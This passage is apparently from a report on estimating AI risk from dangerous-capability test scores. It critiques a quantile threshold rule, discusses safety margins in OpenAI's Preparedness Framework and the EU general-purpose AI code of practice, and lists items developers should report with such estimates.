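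The quantile rule ignores how severe the harm could be beyond the bound. Two AI models can both have a 5% chance of passing the threshold even though one would barely pass it and the other would go far beyond it. Their expected harm differs, so the quantile rule is best used to trigger closer analysis, not to replace the risk model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and includes under-elicitation and later gains in capability among the uncertainties the margin should cover. Neither document specifies how large the margin should be, so a developer could satisfy the wording with almost any margin. If developers stated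 the quantile and gap prior they used, outsiders could check their choice.

### What to report

A risk estimate based on a capability score should come with:

- the versions of the AI model and the test, the elicitation used, and the score with its sampling error;
- the reference actor, its time and budget, the exposure period, and whether the developer can withdraw access;
- the code given to the score, with the reason;
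- the gap prior, the evidence behind it, and the results under at least one other shape;
- the probability that θ exceeds the threshold, the 95% upper bound and the breakdown value;
- the wording that told experts which elicitation to assume;
- the assumed relationship between θ and harm, including any cap;
- the expected harm with the gap set to zero and with the full distribution;
- the date of the next test, and the result that would trigger an earlier one.
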